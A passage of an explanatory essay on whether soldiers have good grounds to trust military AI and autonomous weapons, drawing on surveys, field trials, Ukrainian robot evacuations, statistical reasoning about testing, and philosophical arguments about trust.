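Kahn and colleagues think military education may explain the difference, but acknowledge they cannot prove it. The cadets were also much better at the task, correctly identifying 77% of the aircraft in the practice rounds. The public identified 52%, barely better than guessing, so they had good reason to take advice. The statistical model adjusts for practice scores, but five practice pictures are a rough measure of skill.

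The same paper reports that cadets rejected correct advice in 44.4% of trials, almost the same rate as the public, and calls this algorithm aversion. The figure is probably misleading, because it seems to count cadets as rejecting the advice when they had already given the correct answer and kept it. The number of trials behind the figure is about what one would expect if the researchers had included every easy picture with AI advice, even when the advice agreed with the cadet's first answer.

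The cadets changed their answers in 8.5% of cases when they were told the adviser had been extensively tested, and in 4.6% when they were told testing was still under way. Whether the adviser was an AI or a person made little difference. Trusting a tested adviser more seems sensible, but no real aircraft were at risk, and the cadets' reward for taking part was 0.1% of the points in a course.

*Officers' Perceptions on Cyberwarfare Enhanced with Artificial Intelligence* (Turunen and Keinonen, 2026) surveyed 134 officers on Finland's general staff course between 2023 and 2025, typically with 10 to 15 years of service. The officers strongly supported using AI for demanding military tasks if a person stayed involved in the decisions. Many said they could rely on an AI's picture of the battlefield only if the AI had proved reliable in tests and they understood how it worked.

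The answers changed in autumn 2025, when most officers who commented on whether to restrict AI to routine data collection said that forces should use it as widely as possible. They argued that restrictions would give the enemy an advantage. Officers could accept this argument and still doubt AI, so growing support for military AI does not necessarily mean growing trust.

*Soldier Perspectives in AI and Autonomous Systems* (Mezzacappa, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) reports on four questionnaires that a US Army laboratory gave to more than 130 people, mostly American soldiers, between December 2023 and September 2024. Some respondents said they would never use a lethal autonomous weapon, some would accept one if a human approved each shot, and others would let the AI choose and attack targets. Most were more comfortable with AI that only finds or identifies targets. They expected autonomous weapons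 to make units more effective, but did not regard them as teammates or substitutes for human fighters.

In their written answers, soldiers asked for at least 90% accuracy in telling friend from foe, and some wanted 100%. One of Lushenko's officers wanted more than 95% for strikes without a human to hold accountable. But when the laboratory asked soldiers how much confidence an AI's report about a particular kind of target would need to state before they acted on it, the average answer was between 70% and 80%. People may set a higher standard for autonomous weapons in general than for a specific decision, though only 22 people completed that questionnaire, and an AI's stated confidence is not the same as its accuracy.

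Mezzacappa and colleagues recommend asking soldiers about particular systems after they have used them, to reduce abstract speculation. Many of the soldiers themselves asked for direct experience with the weapons in bad conditions, records of past failures, and tests by people with no stake in the result.

### Good scores and little trust

In 2020, a platoon at Fort Carson, Colorado, controlled armed robotic vehicles from inside a separate armoured vehicle during live-fire gunnery. The soldiers had first trained in simulators and then on the vehicles themselves. *Evaluation of Human-Autonomy Team Trust for Weaponized Robotic Combat Vehicles* reports the results.

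Four crews each completed seven scored engagements and needed at least 70 of 100 points to qualify in each. They qualified in 23 of the 28. The least experienced crew had four of the five failures because it was slow to find and destroy targets.

Their opinion of the robots was much lower. On a scale from one to seven, the soldiers who drove the robotic vehicles rated the vehicles' trustworthiness at 1.57 on average, and the gunners rated it at 3.50. Both groups rated the vehicles' autonomous abilities even lower, at 1.43 and 2.00 respectively. The gunners had never used the autonomous driving, so they may have picked up their view of it from the drivers.

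The crews could shoot well without trusting the robots' autonomy because they depended on it little. They did many tasks by hand, even after considerable training. The scores therefore reflect how well soldiers could fight with a remotely controlled vehicle more than how well the robots could act by themselves.

Distrust is only one possible reason the soldiers did the work by hand. The vehicles were unfinished, had technical faults and could travel only at limited speed in autonomous mode. A driver might have taken over to go faster even if she considered the machine perfectly safe. The trial was also small, with eight soldiers operating the robotic vehicles, and the targets did not return fire.

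The researchers looked for signs of good teamwork that did not depend on questionnaires. They transcribed four gunnery runs and counted words about perception, such as "look" and "heard". These made up about 4% of the words in the run with the lowest score and 6% to 8% in the others. With only four transcripts, this is at most a promising idea, and crews that see more targets will talk more about seeing them.

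### 114 soldiers and a battle buddy

The Army laboratory that surveyed soldiers about autonomous weapons has also run a larger programme to measure their trust during exercises. *Trust in AI and Autonomous Systems* (Mezzacappa, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) describes six events with 114 soldiers in total, mostly infantry. At the least realistic event, 13 soldiers planned attacks around a table. Soldiers at other events watched demonstrations, fought in a virtual environment or used the machines in mock battles. At the live-fire event, 18 soldiers worked with a drone that dropped training rounds, and six worked with an armed four-legged robot.

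The laboratory wrote a new questionnaire because existing ones were too general for weapons in battle. With help from a West Point cadet and two experienced soldiers, it asked people to compare the AI with a "battle buddy", the comrade a soldier relies on in a fight. The questions covered tasks such as staying concealed, giving covering fire, protecting the unit's flank and not shooting friendly troops.

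These questions improve on general trust scales in two ways. A soldier can say that a robot would protect the flank well but might give away the unit's position, which is the kind of functional specificity that Lee and See thought trust should have. The questions also name an alternative to the robot. Scales that ask only about the robot leave this out, even though the alternative affects whether people rely on the robot.

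So far, however, the questionnaire does not seem to measure trust clearly. Mezzacappa and colleagues ran a factor analysis, which looks for groups of questions that people tend to answer in similar ways. They found one group about whether the system works and follows the plan, another about danger and negligence, a third about how the system compares with a soldier, and a fourth that made little sense. They partly blame confusing questions, including some that asked two things at once. The sample was also small for this method, with 67 soldiers across three events.

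Comparing these machines to a comrade may also be a problem, since most soldiers in the laboratory's other survey didn't think of them as battle buddies. Some may have thought the questions didn't apply, as some people did when Chita-Tegmark and colleagues asked about robots' sincerity.

The programme's recordings may be more useful than its questionnaire. Researchers lived with soldiers for a month, from before their first training on the machines until after the mock battles, and attached cameras and microphones to their uniforms. Eleven members of one platoon also rated their trust before and after training and after two rounds of missions. Comparing the recordings with the ratings could show whether a soldier who says he trusts a drone watches it less, or whether his rating falls after it fails. Mezzacappa and colleagues had not finished analysing the data and give no results on either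 point.

The machines also failed in use, so low trust in them might be well calibrated. The live-fire exercise with the drones ended when all three had broken. The four-legged robot malfunctioned too, and only four of its six users managed to align its weapon and complete a round of practice.

### Robots under fire

Ukrainian troops use ground robots on a much larger scale. Ukrainian manufacturers delivered 15,000 to frontline units in 2025, up from 2,000 the year before, according to Modern War Institute's *Networked for War*. The robots carried out more than 25,000 missions in August 2026, according to UNITED24 Media's *Ukraine's Ground Robots Just Passed 25,000 Missions a Month*. A soldier quoted by Small Wars Journal (2025) said the robots mainly carried supplies and evacuated people, and less often did engineering work or attacked the enemy.

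People control these supply and evacuation robots remotely. Dagens' *Ukrainian troops risk their lives to recover disabled battlefield robots* describes operators guiding one through mud and possible minefields for about seven hours to bring out two wounded soldiers. An operator told Asia Times that his team navigates at night by trees, towers and roads. No robot in the evacuations described below chose its own route with a casualty aboard. The American gunnery vehicles could drive autonomously, but their crews seldom used that capability.

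The Ukrainian evidence is therefore of little use for judging trust in autonomy, though it does concern soldiers who rely on a machine when their lives are in danger. The wounded soldier depends on the vehicle, the radio link and a driver several kilometres away, and usually can't take over if one of them fails. A vehicle that loses its signal can leave him lying in the open under enemy drones.

Robots can fail during a mission. *Robot rescue*, an article in the British Army's *Soldier* magazine, describes a six-hour mission to fetch a man who had spent a month with a shattered foot about 30 kilometres behind Russian lines. Halfway through, the robot ran over a mine and lost a wheel, but its operators could still steer it. *Networked for War* gives the distance as 64 kilometres, which is probably the length of the round trip.

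Militarnyi's *UGV Armored Pod Rescued Wounded Soldier During Evacuation at Frontline* describes another case, in which a Russian drone hit the robot about four kilometres into the return journey. The wounded man was inside an armoured capsule, and soldiers from a neighbouring unit got him out. In August 2026, Euromaidan Press' *Four ground robots for one evacuation* reported that Russian drones and artillery were targeting the robots themselves.

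A robot can also draw fire onto the people it comes to help. Dagens reports that a robot brought supplies to a wounded Ukrainian sheltering with two Russian prisoners near Kostyantynivka. Russian forces noticed the movement and attacked with artillery and drones, killing one of the prisoners. A second robot and a rescue team later got the Ukrainian and the surviving prisoner out.

Soldiers sometimes go into dangerous areas to recover broken-down robots. One Ukrainian brigade called its robots "our brothers-in-arms" and said it does not leave them behind, which resembles the battle-buddy relationship that most of the American soldiers rejected. But the brigade said this in a public statement released with a video, and soldiers also have a practical reason to recover scarce equipment.

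### Ninety-nine hours

One evacuation shows how refusing to rely on a machine can be dangerous. *Evacuation of wounded using ground-based robotic complex*, a summary of a New York Times report, describes the evacuation of Oleksandr, a soldier in Ukraine's Khartiia brigade. One night near the village of Lyptsi, a Russian drone dropped a munition that shattered the bones in his leg. He put on a tourniquet and crawled towards cover. Ukrainian pilots saw him move, and one flew a small drone over him to light the way and play a message telling him to follow the light. At dawn, a Russian attack drone exploded ten metres from him.

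Two soldiers helped Oleksandr to a dugout, where a medic treated him and told him that doctors could save his leg. He waited three days because rain had softened the ground and the evacuation robot could have become stuck. When the commander approved the mission, the robot, a remotely controlled Zmii-500, set out after dark, accompanied by aerial drones. Oleksandr's comrades helped him onto it, and he could talk to the operators by radio on the way. He reached surgeons almost 99 hours after the explosion, anaemic and with an infected leg, and survived.

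He had no safe alternative. He could not walk out, and a doctor quoted in the report said that Russian forces treat evacuation teams as priority targets. Some wounded soldiers die while they wait, and others lose limbs that earlier treatment could have saved. In one case Asia Times describes, people went instead, and a drone killed the driver of the armoured vehicle sent to fetch the casualty. Later attempts to rescue the same man injured six more soldiers.

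The commander had to compare the danger of the journey with the danger of waiting. Suppose, with invented figures, that each day in the dugout carries a 3% chance of death and that the ride on dry ground carries 5%. The chance of dying if the casualty waits three days and then goes is

1 − 0.97³ × 0.95 ≈ 13%.

The commander should then leave at once if the ride through mud has a risk below 13%, even though that could be more than twice the risk of the ride on dry ground. If he compared only the two rides, he would always wait.

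The choice between a robot and a crewed vehicle also depends on whose risk is counted. Suppose a vehicle carries three rescuers and one casualty, each with an 8% chance of dying, while the casualty would have a 15% chance of dying on a robot. The casualty is safer in the vehicle, but the vehicle mission leads to an average of 4 × 0.08 = 0.32 deaths, compared with 0.15 for the robot mission. The vehicle would save more lives overall only if the casualty's risk on the robot were above 32%, four times his risk in the vehicle. A casualty could therefore want the vehicle and a commander send the robot even if they agreed on how reliable the robot is. Frolova reports in *Ground Robot Evacuates Severely Wounded Ukrainian Soldier in First-of-Its-Kind Mission* that the comrades of Andrii Krul, a soldier severely wounded in summer 2025, chose a robot because a vehicle would have put others at risk.

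Real commanders don't have these percentages and can't calculate them from published rescues, because military units have few reasons to release a video of a casualty dying on a stranded robot. Similarly, a list of Auto-GCAS saves can't show how often that system works, because it leaves out the failures.

Some casualties also need treatment before they can travel. Vivdych (2026), in *Blood by drone, then a monowheel and a robot*, reports a case from November in which a wounded soldier needed more than a litre of blood at his position before a robot could carry him 14 kilometres to safer ground. Sending a robot immediately could have been the wrong decision for him, even if it drove well.

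### What an order hides

Many Ukrainian soldiers may trust their robots, but 25,000 missions a month doesn't prove it, because soldiers often use equipment when they are told to. The operator quoted by Asia Times described a rule of this kind, under which his team never sends people within five kilometres of the front if a robot can do the job.

An example with invented figures shows how much an order weakens the evidence. Suppose that half the soldiers in a unit trust a robot. If they can choose freely, 90% of those who trust it use it, and so do 20% of the rest. An observer who sees a soldier use the robot can then conclude that he trusts it with a probability of

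0.9 / (0.9 + 0.2) ≈ 82%.

Now suppose the commander orders everyone to use the system, and 99% of the soldiers who trust it and 95% of the others obey. Half of the soldiers trust the system, so the probability that a soldier seen using it trusts it is 0.99 / (0.99 + 0.95), or 51%. The observer has learned almost nothing, because the probability was already 50% before she looked.

The order makes refusal a stronger sign of distrust. Only 1% of the trusting soldiers refuse it, compared with 5% of the others, so there is an 83% chance that a soldier who refuses distrusts the robot. He may still have refused for another reason, such as a broken radio.

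Lushenko (2023) warns in *US military officers can approve the use of AI-enhanced military technologies* that officers can approve systems they don't trust. Kahn and colleagues point out that procedures can require soldiers to rely on an algorithm more than its accuracy justifies. If an operator then follows bad advice, this looks like automation bias, but the mistake is in the procedure.

Soldiers usually have some choice even under orders. Galliott and Wyatt expect soldiers who distrust a robot to ignore it, use it as little as possible or leave it behind, whatever official doctrine requires. Soldiers ordered to take a robot along can still drive it by hand, keep a finger on the stop button or stay out of its line of fire. Researchers can learn more about trust from these choices than from whether the unit used the robot.

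A wounded man's acceptance of a ride on a robot is even weaker evidence of trust than a soldier's use of one under orders. If his only other option is to stay where he is, he may accept the ride even if he thinks the robot will probably fail. Researchers could ask casualties before and after the ride what they expected and what they would have preferred, but only survivors could answer afterwards, so the answers would need careful interpretation.

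Orders can also make a soldier seem to distrust a machine. Oleksandr waited three days for his robot because his commander was worried about the mud, and the report does not say whether Oleksandr himself would have risked the ride sooner.

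## Can a soldier have good grounds to trust an autonomous weapon?

Soldiers may be ordered to use a machine they distrust, so their use of it doesn't show whether trusting it would be reasonable. Some philosophers argue that soldiers currently have no good grounds to trust an autonomous weapon. This argument is strong for weapons that have to work against an enemy who adapts, but much weaker for weapons that do a narrow job in conditions their users can test and limit.

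### Roff and Danks's argument

Roff and Danks (2018), in *Trust but Verify*, argue roughly as follows:

1. Soldiers can trust ordinary equipment because it is predictable, which requires it to behave in a stable way.
2. An autonomous weapon does not behave in a stable enough way in the changing conditions of war.
3. To trust one, soldiers would therefore need the kind of trust people have in one another, which rests on understanding the other's values, beliefs and dispositions.
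4. The ways in which armed forces now buy weapons, train soldiers and deploy both do not build this understanding.
5. Soldiers therefore have no way, at present, to trust an autonomous weapon.

A set of slides by Roff and Danks, *How to (Not) Trust an Autonomous Weapons System*, distinguishes two kinds of trust, thin and thick. A soldier with thin trust knows what something will do in familiar situations, while one with thick trust also knows why and so can anticipate what it will do in a new situation. She needs only thin trust in her rifle, but thick trust in the soldiers beside her, because training cannot cover everything that happens in battle. An autonomous weapon can surprise her as a comrade can, but it may have no reasons that she would recognise. Roff and Danks conclude that, for near-future weapons, more autonomy means less trust.

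The claim about unstable behaviour deserves the most scrutiny, because without it soldiers could trust the weapon much as they trust a rifle. Some definitions of autonomy make the claim true automatically. Michael Mayer (2023), in *Trusting machine intelligence*, cites a report that describes a fully autonomous system as one that learns from experience and is no longer completely predictable. (This Mayer works at the Norwegian Defence Research Establishment and did not write the standard definition of trust.)

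The Pentagon defines autonomous weapons more broadly than Roff and Danks do. Its definition, quoted in *Meaningful Human Command* (Hepworth, Assaad and colleagues, 2026), covers a weapon that "can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator". A Patriot battery in automatic mode seems to qualify, although its computer sorts targets by set criteria. Roff and Danks mean machines that also respond to changes in their situation and plan beyond their immediate goal, so their argument does not apply to everything the Pentagon calls autonomous.

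A soldier may need to predict only some of a weapon's behavior to trust it. A chess player who cannot guess a strong program's next move can still be confident that it will beat her. Similarly, a soldier may not need to know which route a weapon will take if she has good reason to expect it to attack only enemy vehicles. She would still need to know how often it attacks anything else.

### How many trials are enough?

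Suppose that a weapon fails with probability p on each trial, and that the trials are independent. Its chance of getting through n trials without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. A common approach is to rule out any failure rate that would have made such a clean record less than 5% likely. The highest rate that remains, the 95% upper bound, satisfies

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05.

When n is large, the solution is very close to p = 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3.

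| Trials without a failure | Upper bound on the failure rate | Chance of at least one failure in 50 uses at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | about 10% | 99% |
| 300 | about 1% | 39% |
| 3,000 | about 0.1% | 5% |
| 30,000 | about 0.01% | 0.5% |

If an autonomous weapon completes 300 trials without failing, testers can conclude only that its failure rate is below about 1%. To show that the rate is below 1 in 10,000, they need about 30,000 trials without a failure, which would take just over four years at 20 trials a day. If the weapon fails once during those trials, they need about 47,000 in total.

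Simulated trials are faster, but they help only if the simulator is accurate. If engineers keep changing the software, as they did with the AI-flown X-62A, testers cannot simply add the old trials to the new ones.

The 1% bound is an upper limit, so a weapon that passes 300 trials may fail far less often. Engineers also have other evidence, such as tests of its parts. How low the failure rate has to be also depends on the alternative. If soldiers without the weapon misidentify one target in 50, then 150 trials without an error are enough to suggest that the weapon does at least as well, provided the trials resemble its actual use.

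Testers also have to decide what counts as a failure. *Reliability Standards for (Autonomous) Weapons* criticises opponents of these weapons for treating reliability as a simple measure. A weapon could miss an enemy vehicle or hit one with civilians standing next to it, and a good record on one kind of error does not imply a good record on the other. If civilians were nearby in only 300 of 30,000 perfect trials, the upper bound on the rate of harming them when they are nearby is about 1%, a hundred times the bound on the overall failure rate.

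### When the enemy chooses the conditions

The 3/n rule holds only if the trials are a fair sample of the situations in which soldiers will use the weapon. An enemy has good reason to make those situations different from the trials, and can do so by jamming the weapon's sensors, disguising vehicles, or changing tactics after seeing what the weapon does.

Suppose, with invented figures, that a weapon fails once in 100,000 ordinary uses but half the time when it encounters a certain decoy. In testing, something like the decoy appears by chance once in 100,000 trials. The overall failure rate is then about 1 in 67,000, and the weapon has a 64% chance of passing 30,000 trials without a failure. If the enemy discovers the decoy and uses it in a fifth of engagements, the weapon will fail about 10% of the time. The testers calculated their bound on the failure rate correctly, but it applied to the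 mix of situations before the enemy started using the decoy.

More trials of the same kind would hardly help. Five trials with the decoy would probably have exposed the problem, because the weapon would pass all five only 3% of the time. Testers who try to defeat a weapon can therefore learn more about how it will perform in war than testers who repeat ordinary situations thousands of times, but they can only try the tricks they think of.

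When the enemy changes tactics, soldiers have to start counting the weapon's successes again. After 30 successes in a row, they can conclude only that it fails less than about 10% of the time against the new tactics, and they can't conclude even that if the enemy is still experimenting.

Machines can also fail together. If 100 soldiers each have a 1% chance of mistaking a decoy for a tank, and they judge independently, the decoy will fool about one of them. If 100 weapons run the same software, the decoy may fool all of them or none. The average number of errors could be the same in both cases, but a unit can survive one error much more easily than 100 at once.

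The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), an order on military and intelligence uses of AI, defines reliability as performing as required "under given conditions". It defines robustness as maintaining a level of performance in varied circumstances, including some outside the intended operating conditions. Repeated trials under fixed conditions measure reliability. A soldier who faces an inventive enemy also needs robustness, and the 3/n rule gives no upper bound on how badly a weapon might perform against such an enemy.

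This supports Roff and Danks's view that soldiers need to know why a weapon acts as it does. But the explanation does not have to attribute values or beliefs to the weapon. A soldier who knows that a weapon recognises tanks mainly by their heat can guess that a hot decoy might fool it.

### Keeping the weapon to familiar conditions

If a weapon works well only in conditions like those of its tests, its users can try to limit it to those conditions. A commander could allow it to attack only armoured vehicles, only in an area that civilians have left, and only for an hour. Its behaviour might then be stable enough for soldiers to trust it as equipment. Nathan Wood (2026), in *AI, Trust, and Teaming*, points out that the law of war already requires something similar. Soldiers must be able to control a weapon's effects, so they may not use one that is fundamentally unpredictable.

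A commander can limit where and when an autonomous weapon is used and what type of target it can attack, but the enemy still strongly influences what it encounters. Limits also make the weapon less useful, because one that shuts down in unfamiliar conditions may do so when a soldier needs it most.

According to *Reconciling Trust and Control in the Regulation of Autonomous Military Systems* (McFarland, 2022), regulators discuss how people can control such weapons but hardly mention trust. This is understandable, since an operator who can stop a weapon does not have to trust it as much. But she can only stop it if she notices a problem in time, and the Patriot crews in Iraq had a minute at most. She may therefore have to decide whether to trust the weapon before she switches it on.

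### What the Pentagon requires

The main American policy on autonomous weapons is Directive 3000.09, which the Pentagon first issued in 2012. ASDNews' *DOD Updates Autonomy in Weapons System Directive* (2023) reports that the Pentagon revised it in January 2023 but left the core unchanged. Senior officials must review an autonomous weapon before its development and deployment, unless it is exempt. The Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")* also calls for realistic testing against adversaries who adapt, which on paper addresses the main weakness of the 3/n rule.

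These rules may already be out of date. In June 2026, the White House ordered the Pentagon to update the directive within 90 days (by early September) and to review it every year after that. It is unclear whether the Pentagon has issued the new version.

Other policies are also moving towards more autonomy. NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a Bloomberg report, describes targeting doctrine that the Pentagon revised in April 2026. The doctrine anticipates systems in which AI initiates actions while people monitor them, and suggests that US forces may need fully autonomous systems to keep up with the speed of war. It also warns against relying too much on AI without human oversight. A Pentagon official told Bloomberg that the department's AI does not select or strike targets autonomously.

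A soldier cannot repeat the Pentagon's tests, so her grounds for trusting a weapon depend partly on whether officials follow their own rules. In October 2026, the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, reported on ten of the Pentagon's more than 300 AI projects. KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) reports that six of the officials in charge had identified risks in using their systems in operations. Testers are supposed to find risks, so this is not alarming in itself.

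More worryingly, three officials did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor their systems after deployment. If nobody does, an enemy who changes tactics could make the test results obsolete without anyone noticing. Some of the projects were at an early stage, though, and not all of them were weapons. Britain's policy, JSP 936, requires continuous assessment of AI systems throughout their life, according to the King's Centre for Military Ethics.

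Military Times' *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department’s ambitions* (2026) reports that the Pentagon office that promotes responsible AI had filled only three of its ten positions by February 2026. The shortage could make it harder to teach soldiers what AI systems can and cannot do.

Roff and Danks also wanted armed forces to develop and buy weapons differently, so that everyone involved would understand them. The Pentagon has begun to try this. National Law Review's *Pentagon Seeks to Advance Autonomous Warfare Through Project Agincourt* describes plans from autumn 2026 for a new acquisition process that connects operators, developers and manufacturers, and for more Army careers in robotics. The claim that present practice builds no understanding may therefore become less accurate than it was in 2018. But the new process also emphasises rapid testing and fielding,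 and the evidence soldiers will need takes time to collect.

### Soldiers as handlers

Roff and Danks suggest two other ways to build trust, and think soldiers may need all three. An armed force could train the weapon with its whole unit, starting in boot camp or on low-stakes missions. It could also give the weapon a specialised handler, as it does with military dogs.

Wood develops the handler idea in detail. Dogs are opaque and sometimes disobey, but their handlers can still have good reason to trust them. A handler knows from long experience what her dog does well and what is likely to upset it, so she doesn't need a theory of its mind. An animal psychologist who understood dogs better in general might trust her dog less.

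Under Wood's proposal, handlers would work with an AI system while its developers were still training it. They would learn what data it used and what mistakes it made, and would try to trick or break it. In the field, a handler would judge whether the conditions were suitable, and could halt a strike even if an officer had ordered the task. She would be responsible for the result, as is a dog handler who lets a dog off the leash. Afterwards, she would help technicians find out what had gone wrong and have a say in any retraining.

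Trying to break the system may be the most valuable part, just as five trials with a decoy can be more informative than thousands without one. Familiarity alone is limited in much the same way as ordinary testing, because a handler may work with a weapon for a long time without seeing a rare failure.

Wood also expects handlers to develop reliable gut feelings, much as tank commanders sometimes sense that something is wrong with their vehicle. This could happen if the weapon gives warning signs and the handler later learns whether she read them correctly. But a program may give no sign that it is about to misidentify a target, unlike a dog, which shows its fear. A software update could also change the weapon's behaviour overnight, so the handler's experience with it might no longer apply. Wood presents the proposal as a sketch and has no trials comparing handlers with ordinary operators.

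### Performance trust and moral trust

Dog handlers may trust their dogs in more than one way. Wood borrows a distinction from Bertram Malle and Daniel Ullman, who studied how people use words related to trust. Performance trust is trust that someone or something is capable and reliable, and moral trust is trust that they are ethical and sincere.

A soldier can have good grounds to trust a weapon to hit its targets but not to spare civilians. One weapon might find and hit enemy vehicles very reliably but take no account of civilians. A more cautious weapon would hit fewer vehicles because it would hold its fire when civilians were close. Soldiers might trust the cautious weapon less to stop an attack but more to avoid a war crime, and a single trust score would hide a difference they need to know about. Trust also depends on the mission. Wood points out that an army unit might trust a highly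 lethal drone in a conventional war, while peacekeepers might find the same drone deeply untrustworthy.

Wood thinks tests could justify most of this trust, even in a system whose workings nobody can see. If a weapon always held back when a target was unclear or civilians were at risk, people could reasonably, if a little awkwardly, call it ethical. This weakens Roff and Danks's step from unpredictability to interpersonal trust, because soldiers could observe the weapon's restraint. The evidence would have the usual limits, and an enemy could exploit the restraint by keeping civilians near its vehicles.

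Sincerity is harder, because it is unclear how an AI could be sincere. Programmers could make it imitate signs of sincerity, but handlers who knew this would have little reason to be reassured. For many purposes, this may not matter much. When a weapon reports that it has found a tank, the soldier needs the report to be accurate, and she can judge that from the weapon's record without deciding whether it is sincere.

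### Where the dog comparison fails

Wood acknowledges that dogs and weapons differ in several ways. A dog usually errs because of something specific, such as a noise that frightens it. An AI's error may come from bad training data or electronic attack, and may reveal a fault in the whole system. If the AI runs many connected weapons, the fault can spread to all of them, so one handler's good experience with one weapon is little protection against it.

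A handler can often call a dog back after releasing it, but an autonomous weapon might finish its attack before she understands what it is doing. It is hard to hold her responsible for a hidden fault that no handler could have found, but she is more clearly to blame if she used the weapon in conditions that she knew would cause it to make errors.

Handlers may also become too attached to their robots. Wood quotes a 2009 report about a bomb-disposal soldier who brought a damaged robot in for repair with tears in his eyes, and another soldier who ran 164 feet under machine-gun fire to recover one. Armed forces use such robots partly so that people do not have to take these risks. Wood suggests pairing handlers with an AI program and loading it into a vehicle only before a mission, so that losing the vehicle would not mean losing the AI.

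This conflicts somewhat with another part of the proposal, that handlers should see the system as a collaborator even if it is not really an agent. Wood hopes this view will remind them that the system can act in ways they did not intend. It could equally lead them to trust the system too much, and only experiments with real handlers could show which effect is stronger.

### Does trust depend on shared danger?

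A dog on patrol faces some of the same dangers as its handler. An enemy can destroy an autonomous weapon, but the weapon has no life to lose. If comrades trust one another because they face death together, they might lack that reason to trust even a perfectly tested machine.

Shared danger can support trust by giving people a common interest. A sentry has a strong reason to stay awake because, if he falls asleep, he may die along with everyone else. Danger also produces evidence, because a soldier who stays at his post under fire shows something about himself that he could not show in training.

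Shared danger can give soldiers conflicting interests. If running away would save one soldier and expose another, fear gives him a reason to abandon her. Much of the trust between soldiers is confidence that they will stay anyway. A weapon has no urge to run, so soldiers don't need that kind of confidence in it.

A comrade may also care whether the soldier survives, and he can act on this in a situation no one foresaw. He might abandon the plan because he realises it is about to get her killed. A weapon can follow a rule to protect friendly troops, but the rule may not fit the situation. This is probably the strongest version of the shared-danger argument, because it concerns unfamiliar situations, where test results are least informative.

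Mission command, the approach many Western armed forces say they follow, depends on this sort of initiative. Commanders set the goal and the acceptable risk, and subordinates decide how to achieve the goal. Hepworth and colleagues list mutual trust and risk acceptance among its principles, and judge that machines' ability to meet several of these principles depends on context. A machine can be competent at its assigned task, which is part of mutual trust. It is harder to see how it could trust its commander in return, or accept a risk on its own behalf.

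The engineers who build an autonomous weapon and the officers who approve it could share some of the danger by standing in front of it during live trials. Soldiers would then know that these people trusted the weapon, although a weapon that people sincerely trust can still fail later.

### Civilians and robot forces

The philosopher Thomas Simpson made a related argument in 2011, but about whether civilians could trust an army made up largely of robots. He argues that an army must win the population's trust to defeat insurgents. Robots are attractive because they spare soldiers from risk, but he thinks this absence of risk also makes them hard to trust.

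Simpson thinks the most important kind of trust involves expecting others to act from good character. Robots cannot act from good character, and they would sometimes follow their rules in perverse ways. If engineers built robots that could, people would have reason to care about them, and sending them to war instead of soldiers would no longer be morally better. A government that sends robots also loses little if it gives up, so civilians may doubt that it is committed to the fight.

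Carol Lord disagrees with both parts of the argument. Civilians can rarely judge soldiers' characters, because soldiers follow orders and face punishment if they misbehave. Civilians may trust a patrol simply because they expect it to follow its rules, and they could have similar grounds for trusting robots. Even good character might not win them over if the soldiers are foreigners with very different values. They may also care more about how the force as a whole behaves than about any individual in it.

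Lord replies that what civilians infer about a government's commitment will depend on their own beliefs, what the robots can do and the circumstances of the war. A government that kept sending robots for ten years might seem quite committed. Lord concludes only that robot forces could plausibly be effective. Lord also accepts, for the sake of argument, that winning civilians' trust is useful, which some researchers doubt.

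Lord's point about character applies less well to trust among soldiers. They live together for months and see how their comrades behave when no officer is watching, so they have much better evidence of each other's character than a civilian who meets a patrol has of theirs. But Simpson's dilemma may also apply to Roff and Danks's thick trust. If a weapon had the kind of values that justify trust between comrades, its users might have to ask whether it would be wrong to send it into danger. A weapon that had only a dependable tendency to spare civilians would not raise that problem.

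### Appropriate trust and tolerance

Michael Mayer mainly asks how much trust suits each military use of AI. He distinguishes data analysis, autonomous systems and support for commanders' decisions. He thinks misplaced trust is least dangerous in data analysis and most dangerous in decision support.

Mayer also points out that trust in these uses builds up in layers. A weapon may choose targets from data that another AI has processed. If the data are correct 95% of the time, and the weapon chooses correctly 99% of the time when they are, soldiers can count on a correct choice only about 94% of the time. Those who have seen the weapon tested only with perfect data will expect too much of it.

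Mayer wants people to keep evaluating intelligent machines and adjust their trust accordingly. A commander with a staff might manage this, but a soldier under fire mostly cannot. Someone else has to evaluate the weapon beforehand and tell her, for instance, in what weather or against which decoys it is likely to fail.

Jai Galliott (2018), in *The soldier's tolerance for autonomous systems*, argues that military leaders usually treat trust as an engineering problem, when engineering is only one part of it. RUSI, a British defence think tank, argues that armed forces also need to change their organisation, command structures, culture and leadership. It says people can trust an AI based on expectations about its behaviour, without believing that it has intentions or morals. If that is right, thick trust may be less necessary than Roff and Danks suppose.

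Tolerance may also be a more realistic aim than trust. To tolerate a weapon nearby, a soldier mainly needs evidence that it won't shoot her or reveal her position. She also needs evidence that it will stop an attack if she is to rely on it for protection. Some of the cadets who told Galliott and Wyatt that they would deploy with robots may have been willing to tolerate the robots but not to rely on them.

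Armed forces have their own reasons to encourage trust. *Trusting technology to wage war* (2024) points out that they want soldiers to use the technology, but also want the public to trust them and allies to have confidence in what they develop. A demonstration that reassures voters or allies may give a soldier very little evidence about whether a weapon will work when someone is trying to defeat it. The independent tests and records of past failures that American soldiers asked for would be much better evidence.
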